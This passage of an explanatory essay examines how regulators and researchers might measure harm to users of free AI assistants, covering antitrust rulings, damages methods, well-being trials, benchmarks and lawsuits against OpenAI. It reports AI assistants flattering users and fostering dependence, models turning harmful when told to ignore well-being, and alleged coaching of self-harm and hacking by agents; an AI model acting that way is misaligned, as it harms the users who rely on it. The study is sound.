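The most direct evidence so far is a 2020 Google study, which found that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He treated the ability to lower quality without fear of losing users as proof of monopoly power, just as courts treat the ability to raise prices.

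The study shows that Google had little to fear from its users, but not that they were worse off. Mehta did not need to find that Google had lowered its quality, and he accepted that it had the best search engine available. He did see signs that stronger rivals would benefit users, calling the addition of generative AI to search "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing quality", in a passage quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*. Google appealed in January 2026. An authority investigating an assistant could ask for similar internal studies, since a provider that tries a cheaper model on some of its users can see whether they leave.

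The General Court of the European Union considered the SSNDQ test in September 2022, when it ruled on the European Commission's fine against Google for restrictions it placed on makers of Android phones. The Commission had argued, among other things, that a small decline in Android's quality would not drive enough customers to Apple to restrain Google. Google objected that the Commission had never said how large a decline it meant. The court replied that the test does not require a precise figure, provided the decline is small, significant and lasting. An authority can therefore use the idea behind the test without the data the formula requires, but the result then depends much more on judgement. The court largely upheld the Commission's decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and in June 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the EU's highest court to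 dismiss the appeal.

In Germany, the harm was the collection of data itself. In February 2019 the country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' accounts with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites unless the users freely agreed. A regional court suspended the order because it doubted that competition had suffered. The Federal Court of Justice reinstated the order in June 2020, reasoning that Facebook had left users no choice between a service that drew on their activity elsewhere and one that did not. The authority had found that many users wanted to disclose less, and the court thought effective competition would have given them that option.

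This result did not require anyone to put a value on the data. The evidence was that many people wanted a choice that a dominant company did not offer and had no need to offer. In July 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when it examines an abuse of dominance, as long as it cooperates with the data protection authorities. Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave users more control over how their data is combined and withdrew its remaining appeal. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024.

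The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was less successful when it tried to show that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and that the FTC had not proved a current monopoly. He relied heavily on what people did when they could not use an app or had a reason to use it less. When India banned TikTok, many users there turned to Meta's apps. When an economist working for Meta paid people to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, much of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. The FTC argued that Meta's high profits and heavier advertising were direct signs of monopoly power, but the judge was not persuaded. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

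This evidence comes from real behaviour, which makes it much better than asking people what they would do. But a ban is a much bigger change than the small drop in quality used in the SSNDQ test. Someone who would use Gemini if ChatGPT disappeared may not bother to switch because of one more ad. An outage at ChatGPT could therefore show which assistants its users consider next best, but not how much worse ChatGPT could become before they left.

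### How to calculate damages

A court that finds an overcharge of attention still has to put a dollar value on it. Newman suggests using the price that advertisers pay. In his example, a website sells 100 units of advertising at $1 each under competition. It then gains a monopoly by unlawful means and sells 110 units at the same price. The users' damages are the extra 10 units at $1 each, or $10.

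ChatGPT's ads bring in $2 to $3 a year for each non-paying user. If competition would have halved the number of ads without changing the price of each ad, the overcharge would be about $1 to $1.50 per user a year, or roughly $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion a year for 1.1 billion people. There is no evidence that competition would have had this effect, but the calculation shows how a loss that hardly matters to one person can add up to a total large enough to sue over.

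Newman admits that advertisers' prices are an inexact guide to users' losses. If a recession cut the price of an ad from $1 to $0.90, the damages would fall to $9 even though users saw the same number of ads. He considers using the price of a paid version instead. In 2015 AT&T charged $29 a month extra for an internet service that did not track its customers. But customers who paid may have cared much more about tracking than those who didn't. Using the price of ChatGPT Plus has the further problem that the $20 also pays for things other than the absence of ads.

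Newman distrusts surveys as a way to measure how much ads harm users. In one study he cites, almost half of internet users said that online ads had no effect on them. But when people in experiments solved word puzzles surrounded by ads, the ads persuaded and subtly distracted them. This also weakens the reassuring result from Facebook, because if users underestimate how ads affect them, ads will not lower the amount they ask for to give up a service.

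In two lawsuits against Meta, plaintiffs have tried to value data by estimating what the company would have paid for it. In *Klein*, American users argued that Facebook had gained its power by deceiving people about privacy. Their economist, Nicholas Economides, estimated that without the deception Facebook would have had to pay each user about $5 a month. He drew on programmes in which companies paid people for information about their online activity. Judge James Donato rejected this opinion in 2025 and refused to let the consumers sue as a class. The difficulty with the estimate is that a company that pays a few volunteers to share their data would not necessarily pay every user the same amount.

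Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law scholar, is suing Meta in the UK on behalf of tens of millions of Facebook users. In February 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to approve the first version of her claim, which used Meta's excess profits to estimate users' losses. The tribunal was not satisfied that this method would measure those losses, since Meta earned the profits from advertisers. The revised claim estimates what users would have received for data about their activity outside Facebook if Meta had been forced to bargain for it. The tribunal allowed that claim to proceed in February 2024, without deciding whether the estimate was right.

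An example with invented numbers shows how a bargaining estimate works. Suppose a user's data is worth £10 a year to Meta, and she would share it for £2. Any payment between those sums would leave both better off, and if they split the £8 gain equally, Meta would pay her £6. If she received nothing, she has lost £6. But if she could have obtained only a quarter of the gain, the payment would have been £4, and so would her loss. The assumption about bargaining power matters as much as the value of the data, and there is no market in which to observe that bargaining power.

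A court can punish the company by ordering it to hand over its unlawful profits, a remedy called disgorgement that doesn't require estimating what users lost. Newman thinks this may be the next-best option when damages are too unreliable, because the profits are always in money. But it may achieve little against an assistant provider that is still losing money, however much worse its free service has become.

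### When rivals make the deal worse

All these methods assume that more competition would give users a better deal. Stucke argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that it can give them a worse one when firms depend on behavioural advertising, which uses personal data to target people. Firms then compete to hold users' attention and predict what will make them buy, and a company that refuses to track its users falls behind. The UK competition authority estimated that firms earn about 70% less revenue if they do without behavioural advertising while their rivals use it, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Another rival with the same business model would also try to collect data and keep people online.

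Stucke supports his argument with a 2022 experiment on 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group of them. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook, saw fewer ads there, and spent more time on other sites such as Reddit. A platform that removed toxic posts would therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals, and some advertising revenue as a result.

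The experiment shows that toxic posts are profitable, but it did not vary the number of competitors. A monopolist would also have reason to keep posts that hold people's attention, though it would lose less by removing them if users had nowhere else to go. Advertising increased when the radio mergers reduced competition, which is evidence against a general rule that competition makes things worse.

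The two findings are easier to reconcile if users respond more to harms they can see. A radio listener hears every ad, so she can change the station when there are too many. The user of an assistant cannot see how much a company has inferred from her questions, so she has little reason to switch to a rival that infers less. Competition is therefore more likely to restrain visible ads and tight message limits than hidden uses of data.

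Stucke would first limit behavioural advertising, for example by requiring people's consent, and then use competition law to protect rivals that offer something better. Harm would still be measured against a competitive market, but one where firms cannot gain by exploiting users' data without their agreement. Rivals can also compete with a different business model, as Anthropic does by keeping ads out of Claude. Neither solution deals easily with flattery. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, even a provider without ads has a reason to flatter, and comparing it with its competitors would reveal no harm because they all do the same.

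## The view that outcomes should be measured, not choices

People who enjoy an assistant's flattery may ask for a lot of money to give the assistant up, whether or not it is good for them. This is a problem for any measure based on users' choices, so many behavioural economists and psychologists would measure users' health, skills, social lives and self-control directly.

Proponents of measuring outcomes accept that choices are good evidence when people can see the results. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe finds out the same evening whether it worked. But if she used to ask her sister for recipes, she may never notice that the two of them now talk less. In that case, the loss will not affect the price she would ask to give up the assistant.

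### What misjudging a service costs its user

Economists use the term internality for a cost that people impose on themselves because they misjudge or fail to control their own use. Suppose a user keeps going as long as another hour with an assistant seems worth more than the next best use of her time. If every hour seems more valuable than it is, she carries on too long. The first excess hour costs her almost nothing, because it is worth only slightly less than the alternative. The last one costs her the full amount of her misjudgement. If the value of an hour falls steadily, the average excess hour costs half that amount:

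loss ≈ ½ × misjudged value per hour × excess hours

In a hypothetical example, a user who overvalues each hour by $0.50, and so spends 4 hours a month too many, loses ½ × $0.50 × 4, or $1 a month. If she overvalued each hour by $1, she would spend 8 hours too many and lose $4. Because the loss grows with the square of the mistake, a calculation based on the average mistake can miss most of the loss. If one user in ten overvalues an hour by $1 and the rest make no mistake, the average loss is 40 cents, but an analyst who put the average mistake of 10 cents into the formula would get 4 cents.

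*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates the internality for social media. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how long they used their phones. Some participants could choose to set daily time limits for themselves. Of these, 89% did, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

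The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, in which heavy use one day leads to more use the next.

Allcott and his co-authors combined these results with an economic model and attributed 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. They estimated the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Forty-eight minutes a day is about 17 hours over three weeks, so by the simple formula people overvalued each hour by about 55 cents. The loss for the whole United States would be $20.3 billion a year. But they add that people can overuse a product and still gain from it, and cite estimates that single platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more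 than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus.

Overuse of an assistant is harder to define, because an hour with ChatGPT may be an hour of work. Users may also misjudge which tasks to hand over rather than how long to spend, in which case the formula would need excess tasks instead of excess hours. Either way, a more generous free tier is not always better for users. When OpenAI reportedly lifted its cap on free text chats in August 2026, most users gained, but the change removed a helpful limit for anyone who was using ChatGPT more than she wanted to.

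### What social media users gained by stopping

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service and compare their lives with those of a control group. The largest took place before the 2020 American election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest, who served as the control group, to deactivate for one week. Because everyone deactivated for at least a week, people in both groups felt they were taking part in the same study. This made the control group less likely to drop out, and the six-week group less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

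Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and a change of 0.060 would move someone in the middle of the group past about 2% of the others. Going without Instagram improved the index by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Psychological treatments improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

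People who want $30 to $50 a month to leave Facebook may feel slightly better, on average, after they leave. This doesn't prove that they are wrong to want the money. Someone may put up with a little anxiety to keep in touch with friends or follow a local group, and mood is only one of the things people care about. The experiment also included only people who would quit for $25 a week, and they spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so it largely compares using Facebook with using those apps.

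Choices can also mislead when people use a product mainly because others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using American college students who were on TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked what the account was worth to the student if others at the university deactivated theirs, and whether the student would like everybody, including herself, to deactivate.

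Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* summarises a 2023 draft in which users wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves but would pay $28 for everyone to leave. A willingness-to-accept (WTA) survey would record only the $59. The draft's published version also finds that users gain by the usual measure but lose once the harm of being left out is included.

Assistants could trap people in the same way at school or at work, as the study of parents' spending on homework tools suggests. The effect is probably much weaker for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes, because she has little reason to care whether her neighbours use it too. Researchers could ask a class of students or an office the three questions. An experiment that takes assistants away from scattered individuals can't detect the trap, because their classmates and colleagues still have them.

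### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues applied the deactivation method to assistants between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 of their 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to stop for one day. For 84.4% of the 625 users, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

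Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more social support (by 0.10). Their working hours didn't differ noticeably. Stopping had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

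Two weeks after the experiment, when participants were free to use AI again, 442 of them answered a follow-up survey. Those who had stopped using AI for fourteen days were now 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. The two groups still did not differ significantly in emotional state.

Participants' comments suggest how an assistant used for practical tasks could affect loneliness. About 8% of those who had stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks described turning to people instead, for example by asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues, and 19% said they had sought out more interaction. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

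The finding is important but needs to be repeated. The researchers planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3, so an effect of 0.10 was close to the limit of what they could distinguish from chance. More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% finished, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group. This was probably because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If those who left the one-day group had busier social lives than those who stayed, the group would look lonelier than it really was. Adjusting for dropout gave similar results, but it could correct only for differences the researchers had measured.

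The results by type of user are also mixed. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, as one would expect if assistants gradually replace human contact, but those who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or the analysis.

The trial recruited only people who would stop for $40 a week, or about $173 a month, and this is the most serious limit on how widely its result applies. On the curve from the Stanford survey, about a quarter of users would refuse that much, and they account for nearly nine-tenths of the total value. These people may get so much from AI that stopping would do them more harm than good, or they may be the most dependent and have the most to gain from a break. The trial cannot show which, so it would be a mistake to apply its result to all 1.1 billion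 people who use ChatGPT without paying.

The trial also didn't test whether a free version had become worse. Participants gave up every assistant, with or without ads, so the baseline was using no AI.

### When people talk to an assistant about their lives

Other trials have looked at personal conversations, and their results differ. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

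The trial in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* had mixed results. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use. Non-personal ones tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day fared worse, but they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to longer use rather than the reverse. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare ways of using it but cannot show whether people would have been better off without it.

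A French trial did include a control group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the group asked to talk to AI rated such conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

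This is the clearest example so far of people enjoying something that left them worse off. The harm was slight, and the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations. They also told people to have these conversations every day, and people who turn to an assistant only when they want to talk might react differently.

Texting a chatbot did not make students in a Canadian trial lonelier, but it did not help them much either. For two weeks, first-year students texted either a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend or a fellow student they did not know, while a third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students who texted a peer became less lonely. The chatbot group felt better right after chatting but ended up as lonely as the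 journal writers, PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reported. A survey taken right after each chat would have made the chatbot look much more helpful than it was.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In their experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help them. This is an internality in the other direction, since people who undervalue something use it too little.

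The difference may come from timing. A conversation can relieve loneliness that day but take the place of a dinner with friends, and the effect of missing the dinner would show up only over several weeks. In a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so predicted more loneliness later (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). But the study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so something else, such as a divorce, could have caused both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

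The largest benefit came from an app designed to treat distress. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, randomly gave half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women free access to Mindsurf. Its chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question harmful thoughts and change their habits. Over six months, the mental health of the women given access improved by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the control group, about as much as with psychotherapy or medication. They also slept better, missed less work and were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month.

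In the first week 82% of the women with access used the app, but by six months fewer than 10% did. The benefits lasted anyway, apparently because the women had learned habits that they could continue without it. An economist who judged the app by use would wrongly conclude that most of them had found it worthless. Extending access from three months to six increased use by 39% and brought no further benefit. A provider that relies on advertising or subscriptions would have little reason to build an assistant that people benefit from and then stop using.

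These results may not apply to general assistants. The women were in distress and had volunteered for support. The company restricted the chatbot to mental health and had professionals review some conversations. The contrast with the French trial suggests that an assistant's design and purpose matter more than whether people talk to it about their feelings.

### What people can do once the help is gone

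An assistant can also improve someone's work while leaving her less able to do it alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans and analysed data from 1,060 of them. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension for about ten minutes. Half had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems, and for fractions it had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

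| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Skipping measures persistence because wrong answers carried no penalty. The first experiment exaggerated the harm because Liu and her co-authors excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak students with an assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, which tested everyone before the assistant appeared, the gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points instead of 16, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

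How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The hint group did about as well as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated. Randomly assigning people to an assistant that gives hints or one that gives answers would show whether the type of help caused the difference.

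The loss of skill in these experiments was real, but it may not matter to everyone. A shopkeeper who always has a calculator loses little if she forgets how to add fractions, while a child who never learns may struggle with algebra. The experiments also tested people only minutes after they lost the assistant. Only a test several months later would show whether their skills keep declining, recover or settle at a lower level.

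### Scoring replies and counting users in distress

Trials take months, and the assistant has often changed by the time they finish. Researchers and companies have therefore developed quicker measures, which count events in conversations rather than effects on people.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. In November 2025 the American group Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, which gives models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Three AI models score each reply on principles such as respecting the user's attention and protecting their long-term well-being. The group found that about two-thirds of the 15 models it tested became actively harmful when told to disregard users' well-being. INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, uses 368 prompts to check whether a model encourages emotional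 attachment or maintains boundaries.

Such tests are cheap, and anyone can repeat them when a provider updates its free model, but they do not track what happens to users. Building Humane Technology checked its AI judges against human scorers, which shows that people and machines agree about what a good reply looks like but does not show that such replies help users. A benchmark that marked down an engaging voice would have predicted harm that the MIT and OpenAI trial did not find, and one that rewarded warm, attentive replies would have missed the harm in the French trial. To validate a benchmark, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants with high and low scores and see whether the scores predict loneliness or skill a few months later.

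Companies have also published estimates of how many users show signs of distress or dependence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI produced these figures using its own automated detection and definitions it developed with clinicians.

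Rates this low are very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of every million users are in distress, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them wrongly. A small change to the detector could look like a large change in users' mental health. Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because people also turn to an assistant when they are already unwell.

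Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for signs of dependence and distorted judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to undermine a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which supports the case against relying on their approval. But the study measured only potential, which an AI model judged from the text, and the researchers could not find out what users did next.

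Company figures are most useful for comparing versions of a model. If a provider randomly gave some free users a new model and the rate of distress rose only among them, the new model would be the likely cause. Providers already have the data for such comparisons, but outside researchers depend on what companies publish.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics object that this view lets researchers overrule adults. If a woman enjoys talking to an assistant and would not give it up for $100, they ask why her score on a loneliness scale should count for more than her own opinion. Choosing what to measure also involves judging what makes a good life. The ChatGPT trial measured loneliness and hours of work, but not whether people did their work better with AI. Researchers who measured only the quality of people's work might have concluded that it was bad for them to stop using ChatGPT.

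When the problem is self-control, researchers can reply that they are using people's own standards. In the social media experiment, Allcott and colleagues let participants choose their own limits, and about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues discuss some policies that leave people free to choose, such as prompts to set limits and default limits that users can change, and others that restrict choice, such as Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and laws that prohibit particular design features.

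Allcott and his co-authors also distinguish engaging features from addictive ones. People deciding in advance would choose to keep an engaging feature but not an addictive one, even if they use it when it is there. A provider could ask users on Sunday whether they want the assistant to end its answers over the coming week with a question inviting them to continue. If many say no but still answer the questions when they appear, the feature is undermining their plans.

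This reply depends on trusting the plan made on Sunday over the choice made on Wednesday, but some people change their minds. It also doesn't cover unforeseen effects. The people in the French trial had no plan to avoid becoming lonelier, because they had no reason to expect it.

For such effects, researchers could tell users what the trials found and then ask again how much they would need to be paid to stop. If the amount fell, users would be saying that their earlier answer was mistaken. If it stayed the same, they would be accepting some loneliness in return for something they value more, and a regulator would need a better reason to intervene. As a first step, the French researchers' registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), included a question about how much participants would need to be paid to avoid personal conversations with AI for a week. The answers could show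 whether a month of these conversations made people value them more, even as it made them lonelier.

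## The view that regulators should judge conduct rather than total the harm

Experiments on well-being take months, and a company that misleads its users can keep doing so until the results come in. Consumer protection lawyers and digital rights groups therefore want regulators to judge what the company did. Suppose an assistant recommends a mattress because the maker paid for the recommendation, and hides this from the user. The company behind the assistant has deceived her whether she wasted $200, got a good mattress or bought nothing.

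On this view, deception and manipulation are wrong because they interfere with people's decisions, and unlawful use of data is wrong because people have a right to control their data. Regulators don't have to put a price on the interference or the loss of control. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that existing consumer protection and privacy laws already apply to AI, so regulators can act without waiting for new ones. They still have to do some measuring, and how much depends on the law they use.

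### What American regulators have to prove

To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Under a 1980 FTC policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can count as a substantial injury. If a practice cost 100 million users about 50 cents each, a rough total of $50 million would probably be enough. But emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the statement, so the slight rise in loneliness in the French trial might not count, while money lost through bad financial advice would.

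Whether users can avoid an injury depends largely on whether they can see it. Users on ChatGPT's free plan can see the ads below the answers, and can turn them off if they accept fewer messages. They have no such protection against commercial influence on the answers themselves. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users have no access to the training data or methods, so they cannot check whether an answer favours one product over another.

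Regulators can weigh benefits without totaling everything consumers gain from AI, because only the benefits of the challenged practice count. A provider that placed ads beside conversations about suicide would have to show what benefits those ads brought. It could not defend them by citing the $172 billion a year that Americans may gain from AI tools.

A regulator who challenges the whole product loses this advantage. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company, among other things, of offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. Florida pleads all three parts of the unfairness test in a single sentence, relying on incidents it describes elsewhere. If the unfair practice is offering ChatGPT without more testing, OpenAI can argue that the benefits include most of what ChatGPT does for Floridians.

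Florida's law applies even when a service is free, because it covers anyone who provides or offers a service "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise". The state also says that users give OpenAI valuable data in return for the service.

Proving deception requires less measurement, because benefits do not excuse a misleading claim. Florida must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to her detriment. The state cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and alleges that they did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. As evidence of such mistakes, it cites an international study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news. That figure covers several assistants and dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT today. OpenAI can also point to the notice inside ChatGPT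 that warns users about mistakes. Researchers could cheaply test the advertisements' effect by showing them to people with or without a warning, then asking how often they would expect a wrong answer.

Florida's claim about children's data depends even less on measuring harm, because a court would not have to decide what the data was worth. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from children under 13. It applies if the service is directed to children or the company actually knows that a user is a child. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13, while OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over. A court would have to decide what OpenAI knew.

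### What European rules require

EU consumer law prohibits commercial practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic decisions. An authority has to show a likely effect on decisions, but not a loss. It doesn't have to show even that effect for practices that are always unfair, such as undisclosed paid placement in search results. That ban might cover an assistant that searches the web for mattresses and doesn't disclose that a manufacturer paid for its place in the answer.

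Italy's competition and consumer authority used these rules against a free service in 2018. It fined Facebook €10 million, half of it for stressing that the service was free without telling new users clearly enough that the company made money from their data. Italian courts upheld that half. The authority did not have to estimate the value of anyone's data.

The rules have been less effective against addictive design, which keeps people using a service. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) cites a 2024 European Commission review that found the law not clear or effective enough against such design. The review estimated that illegal online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year.

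The EU's AI Act demands the most evidence of harm of all these laws. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. An authority must identify the technique and show that it led people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

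Goutbeek doubts that the ban would reach an assistant that gradually makes someone dependent by agreeing with her. She knows she is talking to it, so the technique is hardly subliminal. The assistant's behaviour may have emerged from training without anyone deciding to manipulate her, which makes purpose hard to prove. And someone who switches to another brand of toothpaste on the assistant's advice has not suffered significant harm.

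Intent may be less of a problem than Goutbeek suggests. The Act covers techniques with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour, and according to its preamble the company need not have intended the harm. Randomised comparisons between versions of an assistant could also provide good evidence of how it affects users' decisions. Significant harm would still be hard to show, especially if many people each lose a little.

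The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to look for risks themselves. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these duties by designating it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The company will then have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. It must consider how severe and probable each risk is, but it doesn't have to put a monetary value on it.

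It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the 159.1 million monthly users OpenAI reported are users of ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. If it treats ChatGPT the same way, the assessment could leave out the ordinary conversations in which flattery and dependence are most likely to develop. The duties cover advertising more clearly, since OpenAI will have to include its ad system in the assessment and publish a searchable record of the ads.

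### The investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, so receiving one does not mean the FTC has accused a company of breaking the law.

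The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, but would not say which dangers. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions recent cases in which AI agents hacked outside websites, so the investigation may have little to do with the deal that free users get.

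An investigation by 42 states is much closer to that subject. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, engagement and retention (the share of users who keep coming back), consumer and health data, protections for minors and older users, and internal policies, according to HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The coalition had not announced any findings when some states went to court.

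On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for teenagers and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average does not rebut the allegation, which concerns a much smaller number of vulnerable users.

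OpenAI will probably also argue that people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer. This defence would be strong if a family had to prove that ChatGPT caused a death, but it is weaker against a claim of deception, because OpenAI could have misled the public about safety even if ChatGPT did not cause any particular tragedy.

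The lawsuits also use a different baseline from an economist's, because the states compare ChatGPT with what OpenAI said about it. A free tier could get worse without breaking any promise, and these cases would not reveal it. But a promise can give regulators a clear standard. OpenAI has said that ads will not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. If investigators found ads there, they would have evidence of deception even if they did not know whether the ads had hurt anyone.

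### Penalties without a damages estimate

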